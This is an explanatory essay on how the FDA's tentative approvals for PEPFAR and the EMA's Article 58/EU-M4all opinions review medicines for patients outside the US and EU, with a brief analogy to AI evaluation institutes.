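# Reviewing for other countries: EMA opinions for use outside the EU, FDA tentative approvals for PEPFAR, and AI evaluation

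## Why some medicines lacked a capable reviewer before 2004

Most countries allow the sale of a medicine only after a government regulator has examined it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for the United States, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does it for the European Union, where the European Commission then issues the licence. Since 2004 both agencies have also reviewed medicines that are not licensed at home, for patients in other, mostly poorer countries. The FDA gives "tentative approval" to HIV drugs that patents or other market protections keep off the American market. PEPFAR, the US government's programme for HIV treatment and prevention abroad, can still buy them. The EMA gives scientific opinions on medicines for use outside the EU, under a programme now called EU-M4all.

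Countries whose patients needed a new drug often had no regulator able to assess it, while the agencies that could assess it were responsible for other populations. Both the EMA and FDA arrangements arose from this mismatch. Government institutes that test advanced AI models may face a similar one, since countries without such an institute will also have to decide which AI systems to allow or buy.

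### What a regulator checks

A national regulator decides whether companies may sell a medicine in its country. To get this legal permission, called a marketing authorisation or licence, the manufacturer submits a dossier, which the regulator's assessors check for evidence on quality, safety and efficacy. Quality means that the factory makes the product to the same specification every time, which inspectors check on site. Evidence on safety and efficacy (whether the medicine does what its maker claims) comes largely from clinical trials.

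Some products are much harder to review than others. Moran, Guzman and colleagues (2010) explain in *Registering New Drugs* that a generic copy of an existing drug is the easiest. The assessor has to establish that the factory is sound and that the copy is bioequivalent to the original, usually by comparing how much of the active ingredient reaches volunteers' blood over time. Nobody has to prove safety and efficacy again. A combination of old drugs in new doses, or for a disease they have not treated before, may need its own clinical data. Novel drugs and vaccines are the hardest because the dossier can run to thousands of pages, and for some, such as the first malaria vaccines, assessors had no earlier product of the kind to learn from.

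Every medicine does some harm, so a regulator has to judge whether a product's benefits outweigh its harms for a stated population and use. This judgement is called the benefit-risk balance. Findings about a product's quality mostly apply in other countries, but the benefit-risk balance often doesn't, because it depends on how common and how deadly the disease is locally, what other treatments patients have, what other infections they carry and whether clinics can deliver the product. Moran and colleagues note that officials in Washington or London often do not know these things about the countries where a medicine will be used, and that the people in a trial may differ too much from local patients for the results to apply to them.

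### Waiting for another country's approval

For many years African regulators mostly handled generics and let a richer country review novel medicines first. Using another body's work in this way is now called reliance. *Trust Beyond Borders* (Parwani, Perehudoff and de Ruijter, 2025) quotes the World Health Organization's definition, in which the relying regulator gives significant weight to another regulator's assessment and stays responsible for its own decision. A well-resourced regulator whose assessments other countries rely on is called a reference agency.

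A company usually applied first to the FDA, the EMA or another Western regulator, such as Switzerland's. After approval, it obtained a certificate of a pharmaceutical product, a document under a WHO scheme in which the exporting country's regulator informs the importing country about a product's quality, safety and efficacy. The company then sent the certificate to African regulators with a full or shortened dossier. Many of them would not start reviewing a novel product until they had seen a Western approval. Companies also preferred this order, for reasons including clear rules, protection against liability and early sales in rich markets. Some developers applied in Africa and the West at the same time, but Moran, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues found in *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* (2011) that this gained the developers little because most African regulators still waited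 for a Western approval.

The arrangement was workable for diabetes, high blood pressure or cancer. Rich countries also had patients with these diseases, companies wanted to sell to them, and the reference agencies knew the diseases well. It worked much less well for sleeping sickness, visceral leishmaniasis or malaria. Companies had few customers for these medicines in Europe or North America, so they had little commercial reason to seek a licence there. When they did apply, the agencies had little experience of the diseases.

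EU law made this worse. *The US Food and Drug Administration Provides a Pathway for Licensing Vaccines* (Brennan, 2009) describes a rule that required the withdrawal of an EU marketing authorisation if the product went unmarketed in Europe for three years. A developer could therefore win a European licence for a tropical disease vaccine and then lose it because there were no European patients. The developer would then have had no current European licence to show regulators elsewhere who wanted to see one.

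Some developers used the laws on orphan drugs, which offer tax credits, grants and a period of market monopoly to companies that develop treatments for rare diseases. A disease that is rare in the United States can qualify even if it is common elsewhere. Moran and colleagues report that by May 2008 the FDA had approved 325 products with orphan status, of which only ten were for neglected diseases: four for malaria, four for tuberculosis and two for diseases of the sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis group. None of the 50 orphan drugs that the EMA had approved was for a neglected disease. The researchers judged that half of the ten American products had little or no innovative value. They also saw a danger in the small trials that orphan rules permit. Such trials make sense for a cancer with a few hundred patients, but they are weak evidence for treating hundreds of thousands of people in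 countries whose regulators take American approval as a sign of safety.

### RotaShield and rifapentine

No regulator has a duty to ask for data that matter only outside its own market. Even a careful Western review could therefore be of limited use to other countries, as two products from the 1990s show.

RotaShield, licensed by the FDA in August 1998, was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. It turned out to carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the gut slides into the next. Its maker, Wyeth-Ayerst, withdrew it from the American market in October 1999, which ended its prospects in poorer countries too.

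In their 2011 article, Moran and colleagues compared this risk with the number of children who died of rotavirus. The virus killed fewer than 60 people a year in the United States. In Africa it accounted for about 5 per cent of deaths among children under five, a mortality rate of 183 per 100,000. If 600,000 infants receive the vaccine and 1 in 10,000 has an obstruction, about 60 will have one, wherever they live. In the United States, that is as many obstructions as there were rotavirus deaths in a year, and a national programme would reach several times as many infants. Among 600,000 African children, rotavirus would cause about 1,100 deaths.

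The vaccine's figure is for cases of obstruction and the virus's is for deaths, so the two are not directly comparable. Most children with an obstruction survive if they reach a hospital that can treat it in time, which is harder in much of rural Africa than in Ohio. In the worst case, where every obstruction was fatal, the vaccine would kill 10 in every 100,000 children. It would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it prevented more than about 5.5 per cent of rotavirus deaths (10 divided by 183). If the mortality rate is annual, which Moran and colleagues do not specify, a child's risk over several years is higher and the threshold is lower.

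The calculation leaves out how well RotaShield would have worked in African children. Malnutrition, other strains of the virus, malaria and HIV can all weaken a rotavirus vaccine or change its safety, so the makers of the two successor vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, were running or planning further trials in Africa and Asia by 2010. Moran and colleagues claim only that the balance of benefit and risk was likely to be much more favourable in Africa. That seems right, and the margin is wide, but it is an estimate. The American decision may have been right for American children but wrong for children in Ghana or Malawi.

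The FDA approved rifapentine, a tuberculosis drug, under the orphan rules. The developer tested it in Africa as well as in the United States, but the trial excluded HIV-positive patients. This left out a minority of tuberculosis patients in the United States, but in some sub-Saharan countries up to 70 per cent of them had HIV, according to the 2011 article (the 2010 report gives 75 per cent). Even with the full American file, a regulator in one of those countries would not have known whether the drug was safe and effective in most of the people who needed it. Moran and colleagues concluded that, as things then stood, it could not be used in African patients.

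### Regulatory capacity in sub-Saharan Africa

The national regulator in the target country, where patients would use the product, was best placed to redo such a judgement, but few regulators were equipped to do so. Moran and colleagues cite a 2010 WHO study for the finding that 90 per cent of regulators in sub-Saharan Africa could not adequately carry out their functions. The figure appears to be older, since *Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (2006), by the WHO Regional Office for Africa, and the longer report that Moran's group published in 2010 both attribute a 90 per cent finding to a 2004 study. The Regional Office also gives results from a 2005 survey of 38 countries, which bear more directly on new products. An estimated 63 per cent of regulators lacked the resources to evaluate new medicines, and 87 per cent said they could not evaluate vaccines.

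WHO's *Assessment of medicines regulatory systems in sub-Saharan African countries* (2010) is based on visits to 26 countries, which held 88 per cent of the region's population. The visits took place between 2002 and 2009 and usually lasted three to five working days.

- In 19 of the 26, the regulator did some technical evaluation of dossiers, at least for generics. The other seven checked the paperwork only, or reviewed nothing at the time of the visit.
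- In most countries the capacity to assess applications for new, innovative products was "almost non-existent".
- Reports on 24 countries mentioned a shortage of qualified assessors, and no regulator had adequate and sustained funding.
- Only two regulators explicitly relied on other bodies that they considered stringent.

The visits were short and were made at the governments' request to find priorities for improvement, so they are a poor basis for ranking countries or tracking change. WHO and Moran's group agree on the central point that most of these regulators could not review a novel drug without help.

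The last item on the list is probably consistent with the habit of waiting for Western approvals, because a regulator could wait for another agency's decision without using the work behind it. WHO found that regulators commonly asked for the certificate of a pharmaceutical product but seldom considered whether the authority that issued it could vouch for its contents. One exporting country issued certificates without checking that it had met WHO's conditions for doing so. Most regulators also had no procedure for obtaining and using a foreign agency's scientific assessment, so they learned that another country had approved a medicine but little about why.

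WHO now grades regulators from 1 to 4 with its Global Benchmarking Tool, which covers functions such as licensing, inspection, laboratory testing and the monitoring of side effects. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning and integrated system. As of October 2025, nine African regulators had reached level 3 and nearly 84 per cent were below it, according to *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa*. Mozambique became the tenth in August 2026, after Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). Earlier that year Kenya was still at level 2 and no African country had reached level 4, according to The Standard's *Kenya in a drive to attain WHO medicine production level*.

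This is progress, but the two percentages are not directly comparable, because WHO measured different things in 2004 and 2025 and the recent count includes North Africa. A level 3 grade also describes a regulatory system as a whole, so it does not by itself show that the regulator could assess a new malaria vaccine without an earlier review to rely on. Pooling experts across countries is one response to that difficulty. The African Medicines Agency, a new continental body, presented scientific and regulatory expert committees for this purpose in Kigali in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

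### WHO prequalification and collaborative registration

Before 2004 the main international substitute for a capable national regulator was WHO prequalification, a list of products that meet WHO's standards. WHO began it for vaccines in 1989, to show United Nations agencies which ones they could buy, and extended it to drugs in 2001. Large buyers such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria use the list, and African regulators have treated it as a proxy for their own assessments. Mixed teams from richer and poorer countries review the drugs, and around 2010 about a third of the reviewers came from Africa. Each country still has to license a listed product, because a listing is not a marketing authorisation.

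Prequalification helped most with copies of known drugs. Of the 280 drugs on the list in June 2009, Moran and colleagues count 241 for HIV. Just over half of the 280 were generics, and another 23 per cent were innovative drugs that a stringent regulator had already approved. WHO did not review novel drugs for neglected diseases. Brennan explains that its vaccine programme was similarly limited, because it relied on the regulator in the manufacturer's country and normally required a licence from it. The developer of a new product still needed a capable agency to review it first. Drug prequalification was also slow, taking two years on average.

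WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which dates from the 2010s, addresses the delay after prequalification. With the manufacturer's consent, WHO gives participating national regulators its confidential assessment and inspection reports. Each regulator then aims to decide within 90 days and can still refuse. A parallel version covers products that a reference agency has approved. Unlike the certificate, the procedure gives regulators the reasoning behind a decision, but it too can start only after a competent body has done a full review.

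### Whose patients the review is for

A reference agency that reviews a medicine for use elsewhere can apply its domestic standards and report whether the product meets them. For a generic HIV tablet, that answers most of what a foreign buyer needs to know, because the original drug's effects are already known and the remaining question is whether the copy matches it. Alternatively, the agency can judge the product for the people who will take it, which requires evidence about their disease, their other infections and their health services.

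Brennan wrote in 2009 that the FDA had traditionally not licensed vaccines with an efficacy below 80 per cent, although a partly effective tuberculosis vaccine could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year where the disease is epidemic. A reviewer who applied the FDA's traditional standard would reject such a vaccine, while one who considered its benefit in a high-burden country might well recommend it.

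A country that relies on an ordinary European or American authorisation gets a judgement about European or American patients. Parwani and colleagues report that thirteen regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean recognise such approvals or use them to shorten their own procedure. Critics have faulted several of the resulting decisions for overlooking local health priorities. The EMA ordinarily assesses whether a product suits use within the EU, but in an EU-M4all review it works with WHO and regulators from countries outside the EU to assess the product for use in those countries.

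## FDA tentative approval for PEPFAR: how it works and its record from 2004

The FDA reviews HIV drugs for PEPFAR against its US standards and reports whether each product meets them. It began these reviews in 2004, when the US government had money to treat people with HIV abroad but no agreed way to buy the cheapest drugs.

### Why PEPFAR started with brand-name drugs

President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR in January 2003 as a five-year, $15 billion plan. People with HIV usually take at least three antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress the virus. Indian companies such as Cipla and Ranbaxy were already selling cheap copies across the developing world. *How Do Intellectual Property Law and International Trade Agreements Affect Access* (Westerhaus and Castro, 2006) reports that PEPFAR bought only brand-name drugs at first. The copies lacked the FDA approval that the brand-name drugs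 had, and American patents prevented them from getting an ordinary approval.

WHO had already found some of the copies acceptable. In 2003 it prequalified the first generic pill that combined three antiretrovirals, and from 2004 countries could buy it with money from the Global Fund. The dispute was over whether a WHO listing should also be enough for a drug to be bought with American money. The State Department, which oversees PEPFAR, decided it was not. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* (Chahal, Koukounas and colleagues, 2019) explains that the department wanted PEPFAR's drugs to meet the same standards as drugs sold in the United States, so the FDA had to review them.

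The government's case rested on the medicines market in the countries PEPFAR served, where the FDA's *Improving Access to HIV/AIDS Drugs Abroad* (2007) describes large amounts of counterfeit and substandard medicine. A weak antiretroviral can fail the patient and also allow the surviving virus to become resistant to the drug. The FDA also wanted to assure buyers that it did not apply a lower standard to medicines for patients abroad.

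Critics of the policy objected to the price of brand-name drugs. Waning, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *Intervening in global markets to improve access to HIV/AIDS treatment*, found that brand-name drugs bought as separate pills cost 2.4 to 9.5 times more than generic three-in-one pills. The same money therefore treated fewer people when spent on brand-name drugs, and WHO had already checked the generics. Westerhaus and Castro report that criticism of the cost forced PEPFAR to consider generics.

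In May 2004, the FDA announced at a WHO meeting that generic versions of patented HIV drugs could receive "tentative" approval, according to the Pink Sheet's trade report *HIV/AIDS NDAs For Fixed-Dose Combination Will Be Exempt From User Fees* (2004). This approval would make the drugs eligible for PEPFAR funding, while the patents would stay in force in the United States. The FDA published draft guidance the same month and sent experts to India and South Africa to explain it to manufacturers. The first generics from those two countries passed the FDA's review in 2005.

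### An existing procedure with a new use

Tentative approval was already routine at the FDA before PEPFAR. *Nineteen Years of PEPFAR*, an FDA presentation (Zeballos, 2022), dates the practice in the agency's generic-drugs office to 1984. A company that wants to sell a copy of a drug in the United States can apply before the patent on the original expires. The FDA completes its scientific review and, if the copy passes, issues a tentative approval. The company asks for full approval once the patent expires.

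Before PEPFAR, a tentatively approved drug waited for final approval. The new policy allowed the US government to buy it during that wait for patients in countries where the American patent did not apply. Zeballos notes that the sale and distribution of such drugs abroad are unique to PEPFAR. Chahal, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *The US Food and Drug Administration's tentative approval process*, describe the 2004 change as a decision to use the process as a basis for choosing which HIV drugs to buy for poorer countries.

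The FDA therefore did not need a new scientific test or a new class of licence. Its assessors could review an Indian tablet for Zambia in the same way as one for Ohio. The FDA can still issue a tentative approval only when patents or exclusivities block full approval. Otherwise, a product that passes gets full approval, and PEPFAR can buy it too.

### The two kinds of application

In its advice to industry, the FDA describes three routes in American drug law, each named for its place in section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A 505(b)(1) application contains full studies of safety and effectiveness that the applicant conducted or has the right to use. It usually leads to full approval, so PEPFAR's tentative approvals come from the other two routes, which let a company rely on what the FDA already knows about a drug.

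| | Abbreviated application, 505(j) | 505(b)(2) application |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | A copy of an approved drug | A new combination, strength or children's version of approved drugs |
| Main evidence | Same active ingredient, strength, form and use as the original, and bioequivalence to it | A scientific link to each approved drug, plus data on any differences |
| Reviewing office | Office of Generic Drugs | Division of Antivirals |
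| Fee waiver | Not available | Possible |

For a plain copy, the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective carries over once the company has shown bioequivalence.

A new combination needs more justification because there may be no single approved pill to compare it with. The FDA's *Fixed-Combinations and Single-Entity Versions of Previously Approved Antiretrovirals* (2023), a draft guidance, asks the applicant to build a "bridge" to each approved drug, usually by showing that the combined pill produces comparable levels of each ingredient in the blood. The applicant can rely on the FDA's earlier findings only as far as the products are alike. If the new pill has a different dosage form, for example, the applicant has to supply data to support the difference.

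The draft also covers drugs that prevent HIV infection, such as the injectable lenacapavir, which a later section discusses. The 2006 guidance it would replace did not cover preventive drugs.

### Patents and exclusivity

An applicant has to state its position on each patent that the FDA lists for the original drug. PEPFAR applicants generally file a "paragraph III certification", in which they accept the patent and promise to stay off the American market until it expires. The alternative is a paragraph IV certification, in which the applicant claims that the patent is invalid or does not cover the copy. A company that wants to sell only to PEPFAR has little reason to challenge a patent this way, and an abbreviated application with a paragraph IV certification cannot qualify for priority.

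Exclusivity is a separate barrier from patents and can be harder to get past. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, the brand-name company receives five years of exclusivity, during which other companies generally cannot submit a 505(b)(2) or abbreviated application for a product with the same ingredient. A patent delays sale in the United States but not the FDA's review, whereas this exclusivity delays the review and therefore any purchase by PEPFAR.

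The brand-name company can remove this barrier for a named generic company by granting a selective waiver. The generic company can then apply for tentative approval, while the protection still applies to all others. PEPFAR's access to generic versions of the newest drugs therefore depends on the brand-name company's consent.

An FDA decision does not give a manufacturer the right to make or sell a drug in a country where someone else holds a valid patent on it. Companies therefore obtain licences or make the drug where no patent blocks them.

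### Inspections, review times and fees

Zeballos explains that the FDA issues a tentative approval only after it has completed every part of the review, including inspections of the factories and of the bioequivalence studies, and found the results acceptable. A tentative approval lacks only the legal permission to sell the product in the United States.

The FDA aims to decide on a new drug application within ten months, or six if it grants priority. For PEPFAR, it considers giving priority to the first three applications of a particular kind, such as a new combination or a children's formulation, if the product is on a list of those most needed. Later applications of that kind get the standard ten months. Abbreviated applications for PEPFAR can also get faster review, under separate targets that the FDA has agreed with the generic drug industry.

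Fees also depend on the type of application. The 2004 policy exempted new drug applications for fixed-dose combinations, which put several drugs in one pill. The law now requires a fee for these applications, but the FDA can waive it if it would be a barrier to innovation. In *Prescription Drug User Fee Act Waivers for Fixed-Combination Antiretroviral Drugs* (2018), the FDA expected most PEPFAR applications for HIV combinations to qualify for a waiver. Makers of plain copies paid nothing until October 2012, when a new law introduced fees for all abbreviated applications, and they cannot get a waiver.

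### Changes after tentative approval

Manufacturers keep changing their products. They find a cheaper supplier of the active ingredient, move production to a second factory or collect data that support a longer shelf life. Since PEPFAR may be buying a tentatively approved drug for years, the FDA has to keep reviewing the drug through "change amendments" to the original application.

The company proposes whether to classify a change as major, moderate or minor, based on its potential to harm the product's quality. For a tentatively approved new drug application, the FDA aims to decide on a major change within four months, and the company must wait for the decision. The target is six months for moderate and minor changes, but the company can make a moderate change 30 days after the FDA receives the amendment, at its own risk. Targets for abbreviated applications range from three to ten months.

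If the change is acceptable, the FDA sends a "PEPFAR Permitted" letter. If not, it sends a "PEPFAR Denied" letter, and the product keeps its tentative approval in its earlier form.

Change requests soon outnumbered the original applications. Zeballos counts 2,194 change amendments between 2006 and 2022, roughly nine for every application then in the FDA's PEPFAR database. A 2019 evaluation by Chahal and colleagues covered 1,810 requests made up to May 2018. About 79 per cent concerned manufacturing and most of the rest concerned labels. The FDA permitted 83 per cent, after a median of five months, and denied only 28 requests. Some of these changes lower the price, since a manufacturer that can use a cheaper process or supplier can charge PEPFAR less.

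The FDA requires the maker of a fully approved drug to submit an annual report. For tentatively approved drugs, it only recommends an annual update, with information on where the company distributed the drug and how well it keeps in storage.

When the American patents and exclusivities end, the company can request full approval. Most of the remaining work concerns the American market: final labels, a distinctive tablet appearance and child-resistant packaging. The FDA may also do any further review that has become necessary. A company with no plans to sell in the United States can leave the approval tentative and keep supplying PEPFAR.

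### The route of one combination pill

The pill that combines tenofovir disoproxil fumarate, lamivudine and dolutegravir (TLD) went through most of these steps. Tenofovir and lamivudine were established drugs, but dolutegravir was new. The FDA had approved it for ViiV Healthcare in 2013.

The generic manufacturer Mylan first needed rights to dolutegravir, which it obtained in July 2014 from the Medicines Patent Pool. The Pool negotiates licences with patent holders and passes them on to generic companies for use in poorer countries.

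Mylan then needed the FDA to accept an application. Dolutegravir's five-year exclusivity ran until 2018, but Mylan had tentative approval by August 2017. The FDA's rules allowed this only if ViiV had waived its exclusivity for Mylan's application. With only a licence, Mylan could have made the pill but could not have got the review that PEPFAR required.

The FDA uses TLD as its example of a 505(b)(2) application. The agency had already found each of the three drugs safe and effective, so the applicant did not have to repeat the large clinical trials. The applicant had to link the combined pill to the approved drugs, show that it could manufacture the pill consistently, and pass the inspections. The Medicines Patent Pool (2017) describes Mylan as the first company to get FDA approval for the combination.

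PEPFAR could now buy Mylan's pill, although Mylan could not sell it in the United States. WHO listed dolutegravir only as an alternative first-line drug at the time, but made it a preferred one in July 2018. By then other manufacturers had followed. In their 2019 evaluation, Chahal and colleagues counted seven authorised dolutegravir products, with four more under review or awaiting corrections.

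The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Enabling broad access to best in class HIV treatment* (2017) reports that the first generic dolutegravir received tentative approval three years after the brand-name drug's approval, the shortest gap up to then, and attributes this to an early licence. The FDA's review took up only part of that interval, and when it could begin depended largely on the brand-name company's willingness to license the drug and waive its rights.

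### The purchasing rule

An FDA tentative approval is valuable to a manufacturer mainly because PEPFAR buys only antiretrovirals that the FDA has approved or tentatively approved, a rule the agency sets out in *President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)*. Zeballos describes the underlying policy as requiring approval by a "stringent regulatory authority", which for these drugs means the FDA. A tentative approval does not allow the drug to be sold in the United States, and the FDA has no authority over the medicines sold in Zambia or Vietnam.

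According to the 2019 evaluation, PEPFAR supported more than 14 million of the 21.7 million people worldwide who had access to HIV treatment in 2018. A generic company therefore needed an FDA review to sell to much of the market. Of the 260 applications in the evaluation, Indian companies submitted 244, South African companies eight, and Chinese and American companies four each. Without the rule, few of these companies would have had a reason to seek FDA review of a drug they could not yet sell in the United States.

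The rule governs what PEPFAR can buy, but each country's national regulator still decides whether to license the drug there. Other buyers use the FDA's reviews by choice. The Global Fund has accepted approval by a strict regulator as an alternative to WHO prequalification, and WHO adds FDA-reviewed drugs to its own lists.

A purchasing rule like this also means that any delay by the reviewer delays patients' access to the drugs. If PEPFAR could accept approvals from several reviewers, a slow decision by one would matter less.

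### American criteria and local needs

The FDA assesses whether a product would qualify for the American market if there were no patents or exclusivities, rather than weighing its benefits and risks separately for each country where PEPFAR works.

This matters less for new versions of known HIV drugs than it did for the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. Untreated HIV is deadly everywhere, and an American inspector can judge a factory just as well for Zambian patients as for American ones.

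PEPFAR relies on sources other than the FDA's review for advice on which drugs a country should use. WHO's treatment guidelines recommend combinations of drugs, and the FDA and PEPFAR keep lists of the products that treatment programmes most need. WHO's guidelines strongly influence purchases. In May 2007 WHO advised a lower dose of stavudine, an older antiretroviral with serious side effects. Waning and colleagues found that purchases of the three-in-one pill containing the higher dose fell from about 104,000 person-years of treatment in 2007 to about 15,000 in 2008.

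Stavudine also shows why FDA approval was not enough on its own. In 2006 WHO suggested that countries start planning to move away from the drug. That November, the FDA tentatively approved the first generic three-in-one pills containing it. The two decisions were compatible because a pill can meet American standards of quality, safety and efficacy and still be a worse choice than a newer treatment. A country short of money might also have had good reason to keep using stavudine, since in 2008 the combination cost $88 per person per year in low-income countries and most of the alternatives cost far more.

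In 2018, WHO and PEPFAR issued statements that dolutegravir might seriously harm the fetus if a woman took it around the time of conception. The right response could differ between countries, depending on women's access to contraception and on the other treatments available. The FDA does not weigh these factors for each country when it grants tentative approval. PEPFAR and the wider HIV community kept dolutegravir central to their plans, and WHO recommended it for all populations in July 2019.

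### What the FDA has authorised and rejected

The main studies of the programme are three articles published from 2017 to 2019 by overlapping groups of authors who worked mainly at the FDA. The 2017 article explains the legal process and how patents affect it. *Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration registration of antiretroviral drugs* (Chahal, Capella and colleagues, 2018) reports that the FDA had reviewed more than 250 non-brand HIV drugs for a programme that was treating over 11.5 million people, and that WHO and the Global Fund also relied on its reviews. The number of patients measures PEPFAR's size, not how many people would have gone untreated or taken worse drugs without the FDA.

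The most detailed figures come from the 2019 evaluation, which used the FDA's internal databases to follow applications submitted between December 2004 and May 2018. The FDA received 299 applications, of which 260 met the study's criteria. It had granted full or tentative approval to 216 of those 260, covering 272 drugs. Each manufacturer's version in each strength and form counts as a separate drug, so several of the 272 can contain the same ingredients. Manufacturers had kept the approvals active for 231 of the drugs, and 140 of these fitted WHO's preferred first-line treatments.

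The FDA turned many applications down at least once. It sent 172 rejection letters, which list the faults that a company must correct before it can try again, to 95 of the 260 applications (37 per cent). The letters gave 264 reasons:

- 115 concerned manufacturing and chemistry (44 per cent).
- 62 concerned labelling, all of them in applications for copies (23 per cent).
- 54 concerned failed factory inspections (20 per cent).
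- 23 concerned bioequivalence (9 per cent).
- The remaining ten concerned packaging, other technical data on how the body absorbs the drug, and similar matters.

Almost two-thirds of the reasons were about how or where the company made the drug, as one would expect when the ingredients are already familiar. This supports the original worry about quality. It is weaker evidence that the FDA kept bad pills from patients, because Chahal and colleagues recorded only broad categories, which do not separate a dangerous fault from missing paperwork. They also left out applications that the FDA had refused to review because they were incomplete, so 37 per cent probably understates how many companies had trouble meeting the requirements.

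After corrections, the FDA authorised 52 of the 95 applications that had received a letter. Companies withdrew 23, and the other 20 were still with the FDA or the applicant. The median time to authorisation was 22 months for applications with at least one letter and nine months for those without. It was ten months for all authorised applications, ten for new variations of existing drugs, and 13.5 for copies.

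These times are close to those for the FDA's domestic reviews in 2017, when the median was seven to ten months for new drug applications and 13.7 months for generics. The comparison is between fourteen years of PEPFAR reviews and only one year of domestic ones, but it doesn't suggest that the FDA gave lower priority to drugs for foreign patients.

The record for children is more mixed. Of the 231 drugs available in 2018, 62 were for children. Only 54 per cent of the 1.7 million children with HIV were receiving treatment that year, and many of the products were tablets or bitter syrups, some of which needed refrigeration. The FDA can encourage companies to develop better products and give them priority, but companies still have to decide that the products are worth making.

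The evaluation did not examine whether companies were producing the authorised drugs or whether anyone was buying them, so a long list of authorised drugs can include some with no customers.

Growth has slowed since the early years. Moran and colleagues counted 100 products by June 2009, of which 71 were generic versions of existing drugs, 22 were new combinations or regimens and seven were reformulations for children. i-Base's *Seven ways to speed up the pipeline* gives 159 generic products by about 2013. In August 2022 Zeballos reported 239 approved or tentatively approved applications in the FDA's PEPFAR database, compared with the 216 that the 2019 evaluation had counted up to May 2018. The increase is approximate because the database also includes some drugs that the FDA did not review for PEPFAR.

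New applications peaked between 2005 and 2008. Chahal and colleagues suggest that the market had filled up, that combination pills had reduced the need for separate ones, and that the State Department had become more selective about what it bought. Fees may have discouraged some generic manufacturers after 2012, but applications for new variations also fell, even though the FDA usually waived their fees.

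### The wait for three-in-one pills

The clearest evidence of a disadvantage to patients comes from the programme's first years. Waning and colleagues combined the dates of WHO and FDA decisions with records of 12,958 donor-funded purchases of adult first-line HIV drugs for low- and middle-income countries between 2002 and 2008.

The three-in-one pill that WHO prequalified in 2003 combined lamivudine, nevirapine and stavudine. By 2006 WHO had listed eight generic three-in-one pills. The FDA tentatively approved its first such pill in June 2006, a version from the Indian company Aurobindo with zidovudine in place of stavudine. Its first tentative approvals for the stavudine combination followed in November, about three years after WHO's prequalification. They included Cipla's Triomune, which the HIV news service aidsmap described as already among the most widely used generic antiretrovirals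 in developing countries.

PEPFAR's purchases followed the FDA's approval dates. The programme began to buy the lower-dose stavudine pill in 2007, and by 2008 the pill accounted for 40 per cent of the recorded volume. Before PEPFAR began buying it, patients who depended on the programme's funding had to take the drugs in a less convenient form. WHO recommends combined pills such as this one because patients find them easier to take consistently, which reduces the risk of resistance. Preventing resistance was also one of the aims of the purchasing rule that had kept PEPFAR from buying the pill earlier.

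Slow reviewers were not responsible for the whole three years. Some months passed before the FDA invited applications in May 2004, and manufacturers then had to prepare them. Some applications may have been rejected and then corrected. Waning and colleagues do not separate these periods, and they say their descriptive method cannot establish what caused the changes in the market. They also did not measure how many patients developed resistance or stopped treatment because of the wait.

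The FDA was sometimes ahead of WHO prequalification. Of the four generic three-in-one pills for the newer treatments in WHO's 2006 guidelines, three came through the FDA's tentative approval and one through prequalification. Manufacturers had good reason to go to the FDA first once they knew its procedure and PEPFAR had become a major customer.

Approval of generics also saved money. The FDA's 2007 article estimates that by buying generics, PEPFAR's supply organisation saved $1.7 million in the 2006 financial year, or 42 per cent of what the brand-name drugs would have cost. The saving was small next to PEPFAR's $15 billion plan, but the programme had only begun to switch to generics. Moran and colleagues later judged that prequalification and tentative approval together had "vastly accelerated" African access to HIV drugs.

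### Does the FDA repeat WHO's work?

The complaint that the FDA and WHO both review the same pills is based on the delay from 2003 to 2006. Each review takes up scarce assessors and inspectors and requires work from the manufacturer. If WHO had already examined the factory and the bioequivalence data, a second examination might add little.

The safety gained from a second review remains unknown because the 2019 evaluation did not compare the FDA's findings with WHO's for the same products. Defenders of the FDA's role can point to its rejection letters, which show that many applications had faults, but we don't know how many of those faults WHO had missed or would have missed.

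WHO and the FDA have reduced the repetition between their reviews. WHO adds drugs that the FDA has reviewed to its own list without starting again. Moran and colleagues found that 113 of the drugs on WHO's list in February 2010, or 41 per cent, had come from the FDA's PEPFAR reviews. This helps companies that go to the FDA first, but a company that starts with WHO still needs an FDA review before it can sell to PEPFAR, because the purchasing rule does not accept a WHO listing instead.

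WHO also still duplicated some of the FDA's work. In 2018 the two agencies started a pilot to test whether WHO could finish its reviews faster if the FDA shared its completed ones. WHO could then pass the file to national regulators to speed up their reviews. Chahal and colleagues called for less duplication in both their 2018 and 2019 articles, so the programme's own staff accepted part of the criticism.

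### Why the programme covers only HIV

Moran and colleagues also criticised the programme for covering only certain diseases and products. They wrote that it was efficient for familiar HIV drugs but less useful for other needs. Developers of a new medicine for sleeping sickness or leishmaniasis, for example, could not use it.

The FDA's generic-drugs office grants tentative approval to all kinds of medicines, not only HIV drugs, and in principle another American aid programme could adopt PEPFAR's purchasing rule for another disease. The FDA could even grant full approval to a generic version of an off-patent malaria drug if the original is approved in the United States. Other diseases have lacked a buyer of PEPFAR's size that insists on FDA review.

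The other restriction, which a larger budget would not remove, is that both application routes depend on drugs the FDA has already approved. HIV was common enough in rich countries for companies to develop and test drugs and bring them to the FDA, and generic manufacturers could then build on that work. Where no company has sought approval for an original drug, generic manufacturers have no approved product to copy and no earlier finding of safety and efficacy to rely on. Someone has to review the new medicine from the beginning and decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the people who will take it.

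## How the EMA assesses a medicine for use outside the EU

The European Medicines Agency reviews a wider range of products for other countries than the FDA does for PEPFAR, including new drugs and vaccines that no regulator has approved. It also judges their benefits and risks for the people outside the EU who will take them.

Article 58 of Regulation 726/2004, the EU law that also governs European licences, allows the EMA to give a scientific opinion, in cooperation with WHO, on certain human medicines intended exclusively for markets outside the EU. In September 2017 the agency renamed the procedure EU-Medicines4all, or EU-M4all.

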